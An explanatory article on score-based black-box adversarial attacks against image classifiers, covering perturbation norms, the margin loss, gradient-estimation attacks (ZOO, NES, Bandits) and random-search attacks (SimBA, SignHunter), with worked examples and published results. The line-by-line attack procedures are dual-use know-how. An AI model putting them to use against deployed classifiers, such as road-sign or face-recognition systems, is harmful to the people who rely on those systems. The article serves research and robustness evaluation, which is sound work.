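# Score-based black-box attacks on image classifiers and why they need a consistent loss trend

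## What the attacker sees, seeks and may spend

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as digits, dog breeds or types of road sign. It can do very well on ordinary pictures and still fail on adversarial examples, which are pictures altered on purpose to fool it, often too slightly for a person to notice. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists this among evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes a trained model's input but not the model itself.

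A score-based black-box attack is one way to find an altered image that the classifier mislabels. The attacker knows nothing about the classifier's inner workings but can send it an image and get back a score for every class. The attacker changes the image a little, checks whether the correct class's score has fallen, and continues from there. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reports that existing attacks of this kind can halve a classifier's accuracy within 100 queries per image on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

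Anyone who runs a classifier that returns scores, or who has to judge a vendor's claim about one, therefore needs to know whether it withstands this attacker. Nobody can answer that without first specifying how much the attacker may change the image, how many queries they may make, and what counts as a successful attack.

### From pixels to scores

A classifier receives an image as a long row of numbers. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. From these the network computes one raw number per class, called a logit. Logits have no fixed scale and can be negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total. For class k out of K, with logit z_k,

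p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

For example, a classifier with three classes (cat, dog and fox) might give a photograph of a cat the logits 4.0, 2.5 and 1.0. Their exponentials are roughly 54.6, 12.2 and 2.7, which add up to 69.5, so the probabilities are about 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04 (they add up to 1.01 because of rounding). The label is cat, and cat leads dog by 1.5 in logits or 0.61 in probability.

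The word "score" covers both logits and probabilities. Softmax never changes the order of the classes, so both give the same label. The ratio of two probabilities depends only on the gap between their logits, so an attacker who sees 0.79 and 0.18, with enough decimals, can subtract their logarithms to recover the gap of 1.5. Only the overall level of the logits is lost, since adding 10 to all three would give the same probabilities.

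### Four kinds of access

An attacker with full (white-box) access has the model's parameters and can calculate exactly how each pixel affects each class's score. In a score-based attack, the attacker submits images and sees the score for each class. In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the top class, not how close the other scores were. In a transfer attack, the attacker cannot query the target, so they alter the image to fool another model and hope that it also fools the target.

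Anything short of full access to the model counts as black-box. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) sorted 164 published attacks by assumptions such as the attacker's level of access, and had to divide access to scores further because some services return scores for only the top few classes. Others return no scores, such as a face-recognition tool that may report only "match" or "no match". The distinction matters because attacks need far fewer queries when scores are available. Chen and colleagues put the number at dozens with scores and thousands with labels alone, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) puts the label-only figure as high as tens of thousands.

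### How much change counts as small

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal definition of an adversarial example. If the classifier correctly labels an image x as y, then another image x′ is an adversarial example for x when the classifier's top class for x′ is not y, the distance between x and x′ is at most the perturbation budget ε, and every pixel value in x′ is within the permitted range.

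"Distance" needs a yardstick, or norm. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three in common use:

- The l-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. Every value may move by up to the budget, all at once.
- The l2 distance is ordinary Euclidean distance: square all the changes, add them, take the root.
- The l0 distance is the number of pixels that differ, no matter by how much.

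Researchers often write l-infinity budgets as fractions such as 8/255. Image files typically store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and classifiers work with the same value rescaled to between 0 and 1. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, therefore lets each value change by at most 8 on the original scale, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

A perturbation that is small in one norm can be large in another. Changing one value in a 32 by 32 colour image from fully off to fully on gives a distance of 1 in the l0, l2 and l-infinity norms. Shifting every value by 8/255 gives an l-infinity distance of only 0.031, but an l2 distance of about 1.74 and an l0 distance of 1,024, because every pixel changes. An l2 budget of 1 therefore allows the single conspicuous dot but not the faint change across the whole image, while an l-infinity budget of 8/255 does the opposite.

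There is also no agreed limit on the size of the perturbation, so a claim of robustness means little unless it states both the norm and the limit. Chen and colleagues use 8/255 for their main CIFAR-10 result. Andriushchenko and colleagues allow 0.05 (just under 13/255) in l-infinity, or 5 in l2, on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) includes 16/255 among the budgets it treats as imperceptible. Carlini and Wagner concede that no such distance matches human perception perfectly. With full access to one ImageNet classifier, they fooled it by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

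### The margin loss

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier assigns any wrong label. A targeted attack is harder because the classifier must assign the wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand.

Either way the attacker needs a single number that measures how far the image still is from success. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, write it out for both goals. Let f_k(x) be the score of class k for image x, let y be the correct class, and let t be the target:

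Untargeted: L(x) = f_y(x) − (the highest f_k(x) among classes k other than y)

Targeted: L(x) = (the highest f_k(x) among classes k other than t) − f_t(x)

This is the margin loss, and the attack succeeds when it falls below zero. For the cat photograph, the untargeted loss is 4.0 − 2.5 = 1.5. The targeted loss for fox is 4.0 − 1.0 = 3.0, so that attack starts twice as far from zero. The attacker minimizes this loss, so, unlike in training, a lower value is worse for the classifier.

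Suppose a faint change to the photograph moves the logits to 3.4, 2.9 and 1.0. The classifier still outputs "cat", so an attacker who sees only labels learns almost nothing. An attacker who sees scores knows the change helped, because the loss fell from 1.5 to 0.5.

Papers differ on whether the formula uses logits or probabilities. Chen and colleagues use logits, while *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) uses probabilities. Both versions always give the same result on whether the attack has succeeded, but they can rank two images differently. If the fox logit in the original example rises from 1.0 to 2.5 and the others stay the same, the logit margin is still 1.5, but the probability margin falls from 0.61 to 0.54. Only the probability version counts this as progress for the attacker. The probability margin also changes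 very little when the classifier is very sure. With two classes, a drop in the logit margin from 11 to 10 lowers the probability margin by only about 0.00006.

In their version, Javeri and colleagues subtract the second-highest probability from the highest, whichever classes those are. That difference can never go below zero, so an attacker who used it as written would also have to check the predicted label to tell whether the attack had succeeded. Chen and colleagues point out that a defender has to use the highest-scoring class in place of the correct one, because the defender does not know the correct label of an incoming image and must assume that the classifier got it right.

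Some attacks pursue the same aim with a different loss. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) raises the log-probability of the most probable wrong class.

### The loop

Score-based attacks share a simple routine, which Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, set out as a short algorithm. The attacker begins with the unaltered image and repeats four steps:

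1. Propose a new candidate image that stays within the perturbation budget.
2. Query the classifier with it and read the scores.
3. Compare its margin loss with the loss of the best image so far.
4. Update: keep the candidate if its loss is lower, and otherwise go back to the old image.

The attacker stops when the loss falls below zero or the query budget runs out. In the cat example, if four successive candidates have losses of 1.7, 0.5, 0.9 and −0.2, the attacker discards the 1.7, keeps the 0.5, discards the 0.9 and stops at −0.2. It has then used five queries, one for the original and four for the candidates.

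Attacks differ mainly in how they choose the next image. Some propose random changes and use only the four steps. Others first estimate which direction lowers the loss, so they mostly compare several nearby queries with each other, and may then move in that direction without another check. These attacks can use many queries in one pass through the loop.

### Counting the outcome

Andriushchenko and colleagues describe 10,000 queries per image as the standard budget in the literature, but Chen and colleagues use 2,500 for their main CIFAR-10 result.

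Two measures describe the outcome of an attack, and they are easy to confuse. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images that the attacker got the classifier to mislabel within both budgets. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test images that the classifier still labels correctly afterwards. Suppose the classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly before the attack, and the attacker targets those 900 and succeeds on 720. The success rate is 720 of 900, or 80%, and accuracy under attack is 180 of 1,000, or 18%. Converting one figure into the other requires knowing how many images the classifier labelled correctly before the attack.

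Accuracy under attack also depends on the attack used. Carlini and Wagner point out that an attack can only establish an upper bound on robustness, so a weak attack overstates it. Andriushchenko and colleagues use the term robust accuracy for the worst case, meaning accuracy against every possible change within the perturbation budget. A classifier could keep 80% of its accuracy against one score-based attack and have a robust accuracy near zero. Chen and colleagues openly aim to stop score-based attackers and do not claim to improve the worst case. That goal is legitimate and may be enough for the question at hand, but it is less demanding than improving robust accuracy.

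The third common figure, the average number of queries, can mislead badly because it usually counts only the images on which the attack succeeded. An attack that fails on all the hard images leaves out the cases that need the most queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues encountered this problem when they compared their own Square Attack with an older method, SimBA-DCT, on one ImageNet classifier under an l2 budget. SimBA-DCT averaged 651 queries and Square Attack 1,100, but SimBA-DCT failed on 35.5% of the images and Square Attack on 7.1%. On the images where every attack in the comparison succeeded, SimBA-DCT averaged 647 queries and Square Attack 352.

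### Calibration

A defender could deprive the attacker of information by returning meaningless numbers instead of real scores, but honest users rely on the real scores too. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car that should rely more on its other sensors when the camera's classifier is unsure. This works only if the classifier is well calibrated, which means, for example, that about 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.8 are correct.

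The usual measure is the expected calibration error. One sorts the predictions into M bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and actual accuracy, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

ECE = sum over bins m of (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total. Suppose 100 predictions fall into two bins. The first has 60 predictions with an average confidence of 0.95, and 51 of them are right, an accuracy of 0.85. The second has 40 with an average confidence of 0.70, and 30 of them are right, an accuracy of 0.75. The error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

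Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of their day were often overconfident, and that dividing all the logits by one constant, the temperature, before applying softmax is a simple repair that works well. With a temperature of 2, the cat's probabilities change from 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04 to about 0.59, 0.28 and 0.13. The label does not change, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that the procedure does not affect accuracy. The division also does not hinder an attacker who works with logits, because every logit margin shrinks by the same factor and each comparison in the loop has the same result.

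Some defences go further and alter the scores differently from image to image, which is meant to confuse the attacker without changing the label. Their designers then have to show that users lose little. Chen and colleagues say that their defence lowers calibration error, while Javeri and colleagues cap the total change to the returned probabilities. These assurances are not equivalent. Calibration error is computed from averages within each bin, so a defence can raise the confidence of some images and lower that of others without changing the error, as long as the images stay in their bins and the shifts cancel within each bin.

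## Estimating the gradient from scores

A gradient-estimation attack approximates the gradient of the margin loss, which is a list of slopes, one for each pixel value. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises when that value increases and the others stay fixed. To reduce the loss, the attacker lowers the values with positive slopes and raises those with negative slopes. An attacker with full access to the model can compute the whole gradient with a single backward pass through the network. A black-box attacker has to estimate it from scores, and most of the progress in these attacks has come from doing so with fewer queries.

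### One pixel value at a time

The obvious method is to nudge one value up a little and query, nudge it down by the same amount and query again, then divide the difference in loss by the distance between the two images:

slope_i ≈ [L(x + h·e_i) − L(x − h·e_i)] / (2h)

Here h is a small number and e_i is a list with one entry per pixel value, with a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere. This is a two-sided finite difference. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) builds an attack on it with h set to 0.0001. The estimate is accurate, since its error shrinks with the square of h, but it requires two queries for every pixel value. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the attacker needs 301,056 queries to estimate one full gradient before making any change to the image. The usual budget for a whole attack is 10,000 queries, about a thirtieth of that.

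ZOO therefore estimates only part of the gradient at a time. It picks 128 values at random, estimates their slopes with 256 queries, updates those values and picks again. Adam, a standard update rule for training neural networks, sets the size of each change from running averages of past slopes. On large images, ZOO also searches for a perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, and enlarges it to full size. If this grid is too coarse, the attack moves to a finer one and concentrates on the regions where the pixels have changed most.

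The probability margin barely changes when a classifier assigns nearly all the probability to one class, so ZOO takes logarithms of the probabilities and uses the logit margin instead.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested ZOO on Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier that takes images of 299 by 299 pixels. Without a target class, the attack succeeded on 88.9% of 150 images. Each attack could run for 1,500 rounds of 128 slopes, or 384,000 queries at two queries per slope. They also tried a deliberately hard targeted case, in which the classifier had to label a photograph of a bagel as a "grand piano". The attack first succeeded in round 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. ZOO therefore showed that scores alone were enough for an attack, but only if the attacker could make a very large number of queries. *AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2019) later cut ZOO's mean query count by at least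 93% on three datasets without lowering the success rate.

### All pixel values at once

An approach that needs fewer queries changes all the pixel values at once along a random direction and measures the slope of the loss in that direction. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) took this approach from natural evolution strategies (NES), a family of optimization methods that need only a function's values, not its slopes.

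The derivation begins by replacing the loss at x with the average loss over a small cloud of images around x:

L_σ(x) = E[L(x + σu)]

The direction u has one independent draw from the standard normal distribution for each pixel value, σ is the probe size, and E is the average over all draws of u. When σ is small, L_σ has nearly the same gradient as L. L_σ is useful because an attacker can estimate its gradient from scores alone.

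To see why, write z = x + σu for a point in the cloud. The probability density of z is proportional to exp(−|z − x|² / (2σ²)). Moving x shifts this density but leaves the loss at any fixed point z unchanged, so only the density needs differentiating. Its derivative with respect to x is the density itself times (z − x)/σ², which equals u/σ. Therefore

∇L_σ(x) = (1/σ) · E[L(x + σu) · u]

The attacker can compute everything on the right-hand side, because they drew the directions and can query the losses. In effect, they multiply each random direction by the loss they found there and average the results.

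Used directly, the formula is too noisy to be practical. Suppose the loss is about 1.5 throughout the cloud and σ is 0.001. Each query then contributes a random direction multiplied by roughly 1,500, and the information about slopes is in the small differences between those multipliers. The contribution from the constant part of the loss averages out to zero, but only after a huge number of queries.

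Paired probes solve this. Since u and −u are equally likely, the attacker can query both and subtract. With n pairs the estimate is

ĝ = (1/n) · Σ { [L(x + σu_i) − L(x − σu_i)] / (2σ) } · u_i

The shared 1.5 cancels, leaving the slope along u_i in the braces. This slope is close to g·u_i, where g is the true gradient and the dot means multiplying matching entries and summing the results. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) point out in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, an earlier version of the paper, that NES with paired probes is the finite-difference method along random directions instead of single pixels.

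Other attacks subtract the loss at x itself, which is the form Dashtbani and colleagues give for this whole class of attack. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) do this in *Towards Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversary with Zeroth-Order Natural Gradient Descent*, so they need n + 1 queries for n directions instead of 2n. However, curvature in the loss distorts this estimate. Paired probes cancel the main effect of curvature because it is equal on both sides.

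### The attack line by line

The attacker starts with the original image x₀, a perturbation budget ε in the l-infinity norm, a probe size σ, a number of pairs n and a step size η.

1. Set x to x₀.
2. Query x. Stop if its margin loss is below zero.
3. Set a running total g to zero for every pixel value.
4. Draw a random direction u. Query x + σu and x − σu, and add [L(x + σu) − L(x − σu)]·u to g. Do this n times.
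5. Divide g by 2nσ.
6. Replace x with x − η·sign(g), which moves every value by exactly η against its estimated slope.
7. Clip every value so that it lies within ε of its original and within the permitted pixel range.
8. Return to line 2, unless the query budget has run out.

Line 6 uses only the signs of g because, under an l-infinity budget, if the loss is linear, the best step moves every input value the full distance, however steep or shallow its own slope. Under an l2 budget, the attacker instead divides g by its length, which preserves the relative sizes of its entries. Line 7 projects the result back into the perturbation budget.

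Choosing the probe size involves a compromise. A small probe measures the slope close to x, but the two losses may differ by too little to show up in the scores. A larger one makes the difference clearer but averages the slope over a wider region. Rounding the image can also erase most of a small probe. Ilyas and colleagues used a σ of 0.001, about a quarter of one level on the 0-to-255 scale. If the attacker had to save each probe as an ordinary image file, around 95% of the values in an unaltered photograph would round back to what they were.

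Probe sizes from different papers are also hard to compare, because the directions may differ in length. On Inception-v3, a normal random direction has a length of about 518, the square root of 268,203, so a σ of 0.001 puts the probe at an l2 distance of 0.52 from the image. Zhao and colleagues' algorithm draws directions of length 1, so their listed probe size of 1 puts the probe only about twice as far from the image, even though it is a thousand times larger than 0.001.

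Using more query pairs per estimate gives a better direction but leaves fewer steps. With 10,000 queries, 50 pairs per estimate allow about 100 steps, and 500 pairs allow about 10. A large step size brings the image to the perturbation limit ε quickly. If η is 0.01 and ε is 0.05, five steps in the same direction reach it. With smaller steps, the attack combines more estimates before reaching the limit, so their individual errors have more chance to cancel.

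### An example with two pixels

Suppose an image has two pixel values, its current loss is 1.5, and the true gradient of the loss is (2, −1). The attacker uses a probe size of 0.01 and randomly draws the directions (1, 0.5) and (−0.5, 1). Assume the loss is linear and the scores are exact.

| Direction u | L(x + σu) | L(x − σu) | Slope along u | Slope × u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 1.515 | 1.485 | 1.5 | (1.5, 0.75) |
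| (−0.5, 1) | 1.480 | 1.520 | −2 | (1, −2) |

The average of the last column is (1.25, −0.625). This is the true gradient multiplied by 0.625, so it points in the same direction. A signed step of 0.01 lowers the first value, raises the second and reduces the loss from 1.5 to 1.47.

This perfect result depended on having as many directions as pixels, all of equal length and orthogonal (at right angles) to each other. With the first direction alone, the estimate would be (1.5, 0.75), which has the wrong sign for the second pixel. The loss would still fall, but only to 1.49.

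Two directions that nearly coincide are not much better. If the second draw had been (1, 1), its slope would have been 1 and the average (1.25, 0.875), again with the wrong sign for the second pixel. The four queries would still have been enough to determine the gradient, since solving the two equations for a slope of 1.5 along (1, 0.5) and a slope of 1 along (1, 1) gives only (2, −1). NES averages instead, as if the directions did not overlap.

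### The same estimate with 150,528 values

Overlap between random directions hardly matters for a real image, because directions in so many dimensions are almost orthogonal. The problem is that the attacker can test so few of them.

The usual measure of agreement between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. To find it for an NES estimate, let d be the number of pixel values and give the true gradient g a length of 1. Each pair contributes (g·u)·u. Along g, that contribution has size (g·u)², which averages 1. At right angles to g it is a random vector with a typical length of √d, and averaging n such vectors reduces the length to about √(d/n). The estimate is therefore a correct part of length 1 plus an error of length √(d/n), and

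cosine ≈ 1 / √(1 + d/n) = √(n / (n + d))

With 50 pairs of queries and an image of 150,528 values, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is about 0.018, an angle of 89 degrees. Raising the cosine to 0.5 would take about 50,000 pairs, or 100,000 queries.

Even an estimate this bad is useful, because its error is at right angles to the gradient, and a small move in that direction barely changes the loss. Most of the step is wasted, but the small remainder lowers the loss. Suppose every pixel value has a slope of either 0.001 or −0.001. A signed step of 0.01 with every sign correct would lower the loss by about 1.5. An estimate from 50 pairs of queries gets about 50.7% of the signs right, so nearly all the changes cancel and the loss falls by about 0.022. That is about a seventieth of the reduction from the perfect step, using about one three-thousandth of the queries that a full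 two-sided gradient needs.

Combining estimates from successive steps also improves accuracy, because their errors are unrelated and partly cancel, while the correct parts add up for as long as the gradient keeps roughly the same direction. Ilyas and colleagues use this by adding momentum, a running average of past estimates. If the gradient never changed, 100 steps of 50 pairs would be as accurate as one estimate from 5,000 pairs, with a cosine of 0.18. This is a best case, because real gradients drift as the image moves and the clipping in line 7 removes any movement beyond the budget.

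*Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) used the true gradient to test how accurate an estimate has to be. For each of 1,000 ImageNet images, a random 20% of the signs were set correctly and the rest were chosen by coin toss, so about 60% were right overall. One step of 0.05 along these signs made the classifier mislabel more than 60% of the images. So an attacker can get far even when most of the signs are guessed. The experiment does not show that a single NES estimate would be enough, because 50 pairs get only about 51% of the signs right, and the attack succeeds by repeating the step.

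### Results with full scores

Ilyas and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 with 1,000 random ImageNet test images and gave each a random target class. They allowed a change of up to 0.05 in l-infinity norm, took steps of 0.01 and used a population of 50. In the paper's text, a population of 50 means 25 pairs of probes, but the printed algorithm would draw 50 pairs, so one gradient estimate takes either 50 or 100 queries.

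The attack succeeded on 99.2% of the images with a median of 11,550 queries. This was a large advance in 2018, since earlier methods needed millions of queries for a targeted attack on ImageNet. The success rate depends on a generous limit of one million queries per image, and fewer than half of the attacks could have finished within the 10,000 queries that later became standard. The 2017 version reports the same success rate with a mean of 24,780 queries. If the two sets of runs are comparable, a minority of the images took a large share of the total queries. On CIFAR-10, where the images are much smaller, the 2017 version reports 99.6% success and a mean of 4,910 queries.

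### When only the top scores come back

The targeted attack described so far doesn't work if a service returns scores for only the top few classes. If the target is "dog" and the photograph shows skiers, "dog" is probably missing from the list, so the attacker has no score to increase.

Ilyas and colleagues get round this by starting from the other end. The attacker begins with a photograph of the target class, which the classifier already ranks at the top, and gradually makes it look like the original image:

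1. Take an image of the target class and clip every value to within 0.5 of the original image.
2. Estimate the gradient of the target's score with NES, and step in the direction that raises it.
3. If the target has dropped out of the returned classes, try a shorter step. If even the shortest fails, loosen the distance limit slightly and tighten it more slowly from then on.
4. Otherwise accept the step and tighten the limit by 0.001.
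5. Stop when the limit has come down to 0.05 and the target is the top class.

The intermediate images are far outside the perturbation budget, which does not matter because only the final one has to pass as the original.

In the hardest case tested in the 2018 paper, the classifier returns only the top label and its score. The attack succeeded on 93.6% of the images with a median of 49,624 queries, about four times as many as with full scores. Some of those queries are due to the schedule. Lowering the perturbation limit from 0.5 to 0.05 in steps of 0.001 takes at least 450 rounds, or 22,500 queries at 50 per estimate and 45,000 at 100. A faster schedule might well have lowered the median. The earlier version of the paper, which used scores for the top ten classes, reports 95.5% success and a mean of 104,342 queries. The 2018 paper also describes using the method on Google Cloud Vision,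 a commercial image-labelling service.

### Bandits: reusing what earlier queries found

NES estimates the gradient almost from scratch at every step. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry concluded that combining the same queries more cleverly could not improve the estimate if the attacker knows nothing about the gradient beforehand. The best estimate is then least squares, which solves the equations as in the two-pixel example, and they prove a bound on how far NES can fall short of it. For 100 queries on an ImageNet-sized image, the bound exceeds the largest possible gap, so it doesn't limit the gap. Their conclusion still holds, because so few directions in so many dimensions hardly overlap, which leaves little to correct.

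Reducing the number of queries therefore requires prior information about the gradient, and *Prior Convictions* identifies two sources of it. First, the gradients at successive steps of an NES attack have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, so the last gradient is a good first guess at the next. Second, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, just as they tend to have similar colours, so averaging the gradient over square tiles keeps much of its direction.

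Their attack takes its name, Bandits, from bandit optimization, in which a player chooses repeatedly and learns only the loss of each choice made. The attacker keeps a list v, the current guess at the gradient, and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random direction u and form two altered guesses, v + δu and v − δu, where δ sets how far they differ.
2. Move the image a short way along each guess and query both results.
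3. Shift v towards the guess that gave the higher loss, in proportion to the difference.
4. Step the image against v, project it back into the budget, and keep v for the next round.

Each round of Bandits uses two queries and updates the image. Where the loss is close to linear, v cancels out of the comparison in line 2, and the round just adds one more NES pair to a running total. Bandits is then much like NES, except that it accumulates estimates over many rounds.

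For the tiles, v holds one number per 6-by-6 square in each colour channel, which cuts the 268,203 values of an Inception-v3 image to about 7,500. By the cosine formula, dividing the dimensions by 36 raises the cosine similarity of a poor estimate about sixfold for the same number of pairs. However, this is similarity to the tiled gradient, which agrees only partly with the real one.

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry compared the methods on 10,000 ImageNet images, with no target class and a limit of 10,000 queries. These are their l-infinity results on Inception-v3:

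| Attack | Failure rate | Mean queries on its own successes | Mean queries on images where NES succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| Bandits, earlier gradients only | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
| Bandits, earlier gradients and tiles | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |

The average in the middle row is also misleading. Reusing earlier gradients takes 30% fewer queries than NES on the images where NES also succeeds, even though the row's overall average is slightly higher than that of NES. Adding the tiles reduces the number of queries further.

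Under an l2 budget, Bandits with both kinds of knowledge failed less often than NES on Inception-v3 (15.5% of images against 34.4%), but more often on another classifier, VGG16 (17.2% against 11.6%). The settings had been tuned on Inception-v3 and were not adjusted for VGG16. Anyone testing a classifier with Bandits should therefore retune the attack before concluding from its failures that the classifier is robust.

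### ZO-signSGD and later refinements

ZO-signSGD, a general optimization method, appeared in attack comparisons soon afterwards. "ZO" stands for zeroth-order, meaning that the method uses a function's values but not its slopes. *ZO-AdaMM* (2019) describes the method as estimating the gradient from differences in loss at random points, then stepping along the sign of the estimate. Using the sign makes the method more robust, because a few probes with unusually large differences can inflate the whole estimate, but estimates of (1.25, −0.625) and (125, −62.5) lead to the same signed step.

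That is very nearly the NES attack described above. *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (2020) classes NES, as attackers use it, as ZO-signSGD with a projection added. The two methods differ more in origin and detail than in principle, so a classifier that withstands both has not passed two independent tests. Basic ZO-signSGD differs more from Bandits, because it neither carries a guess from step to step nor groups pixels into tiles. Under an l2 budget, taking signs wastes part of the permitted distance, because it moves a value with almost no slope as far as one with a steep slope.

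*Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) tested ZO-signSGD on three ImageNet classifiers with an l-infinity budget. The attack failed on 10.6%, 7.8% and 2.2% of images and averaged 927, 887 and 687 queries. The paper found Bandits perhaps slightly more efficient.

Zhao and colleagues tried to get more out of each query. The scores they collect for the loss also show how quickly the correct class's probability changes, and their method, ZO-NGD, uses this to rescale each step at no extra cost. They compared four attacks on Inception-v3 with 1,000 images that it had labelled correctly:

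| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries on successes |
|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 98.9% | 16,800 |
| NES | 94.6% | 1,325 |
| Bandits | 96.1% | 791 |
| ZO-NGD | 97% | 582 |

The order is plausible, but the absolute numbers make all four attacks look better than they are. ZO-NGD's perturbation budget here was 0.2 in l-infinity, or 51 levels out of 255, which is four times what Ilyas and colleagues allowed and plainly visible in many photographs. The 16,800 queries for ZOO also aren't comparable with the 384,000 that its designers allowed per image, because ZOO as they ran it has no fixed perturbation budget and keeps querying after its first success to shrink the perturbation.

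## Searching without a gradient

A random-search attack repeatedly proposes a change to the image and compares the loss with and without it, never estimating a gradient. The general method dates from 1963, and attacks built on it differ mainly in the changes they propose.

### The accept-or-reject rule

Let x be the best image so far and δ the proposed change. The attacker keeps the change only if this difference is negative:

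h = L(x + δ) − L(x)

Each proposal takes one query, because the attacker already knows L(x). Only the sign of h matters, so the attacker accepts a drop of 0.001 as readily as a drop of 0.5.

Keeping a small random change only if it lowers the loss reduces the loss as much per query as testing changes in pairs, even though it rejects about half of them. Suppose the loss is linear with gradient g, and δ is a random direction of length s in d dimensions. Then the change in loss, h = g·δ, is roughly normal with mean zero and standard deviation s|g|/√d. Rejecting the increases leaves an average reduction of about 0.4 standard deviations per query. An attacker who tries both x + δ and x − δ, where x is the current image, and moves to the better one gains an average of about 0.8 standard deviations but uses two queries.

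Random search has to get its advantage over gradient estimation from its proposals. Estimating a gradient requires probes small enough that the loss is nearly linear between them. Random search only accepts or rejects each proposal, so its proposals can be as large as the perturbation budget allows and take whatever shape affects the network most.

Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that random search eventually reaches a point where the gradient is close to zero, if the loss is smooth and the search has no boundaries. Their bound on the gradient shrinks with the square root of the number of steps, so halving the bound takes four times as many steps. The evidence for these attacks is still mainly experimental, because the classifier may label the image correctly even where the gradient is close to zero, and the proof covers a variant of their attack rather than the final version.

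### SimBA: one direction at a time

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced SimBA, which works through a fixed list of directions. Each direction has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others. With a step size η, the attack runs as follows:

1. Query the original image and note the probability of the correct class.
2. Pick a direction q that the attack has not yet used.
3. Query x + ηq. If the probability falls, keep the change and go back to line 2.
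4. Otherwise query x − ηq, and keep that change if the probability falls.
5. Go back to line 2, unless the label has changed or the query budget has run out.

As *Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicle Technology* (2021) explains, trying the plus step first saves a query whenever it works. On a linear loss, one of the two signs works unless the slope is zero, so each direction takes 1.5 queries on average. In a targeted attack, the attacker keeps the changes that raise the target class's probability.

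SimBA doesn't need to project the image back into an l2 budget at every step. Its step directions are at right angles, so their squared lengths add up. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) gives the resulting limit of η√T on the perturbation's l2 length after T steps of size η. With a step size of 0.2, the attacker can accept 625 changes without exceeding an l2 distance of 5.

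The simplest list of directions has one entry per pixel value. The other common choice is the discrete cosine transform (DCT) basis, in which each direction is a pattern of waves across the whole image. Broad, low-frequency waves are more likely to fool a classifier than fine ones. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) tests a list derived from gradients. This list clearly beat single pixels but only matched the DCT basis, which suggests that a better fixed list would improve SimBA little.

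Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that, whichever list of directions it uses, SimBA makes only small changes and cannot undo a bad one, because every later direction is at right angles to the direction of that change. Under an l2 budget of 5, SimBA with the DCT failed on 12.7% of images on ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet classifier, and on 7.9% on VGG-16. Their own Square Attack failed on 0.7% and 0.8%, respectively.

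### SignHunter: flipping blocks of signs

Under an l-infinity budget ε, successful perturbations usually move almost every pixel value by the full ε, up or down. The attacker can therefore stop asking how far to move each value and search only for the right signs. SignHunter, from *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019), does this in blocks:

1. Give every pixel value a sign, and move it by ε in that direction.
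2. Divide the image into a few large blocks.
3. Flip all the signs in one block and query. Keep the flip if the loss falls.
4. After trying every block, divide the image into smaller blocks and repeat.

On a linear loss, flipping a block from plus to minus changes the loss by −2ε times the sum of the slopes in the block. Suppose a block has 100 values with slopes of equal size, 60 positive and 40 negative. One query can establish that minus is the better sign for the block as a whole, and choosing it sets 60 of the 100 values correctly. Flipping smaller blocks can then correct some of the other 40.

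The number of queries grows quickly as the blocks shrink. If every round halves them, the first ten rounds take 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 queries. On an image with 150,528 values, each block still holds about 294 values at that point. A limit of 10,000 queries allows enough rounds to shrink the blocks to about 37 values each. So SignHunter, like Bandits with its tiles, depends on neighbouring pixels having similar slopes.

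Researchers disagree about which family it belongs to. Chen and colleagues list it as random search. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that runs 29 query-based attacks in one code base, lists it under gradient estimation because the signs it finds estimate the gradient's signs. In practice it has the large steps and the accept-or-reject rule of random search.

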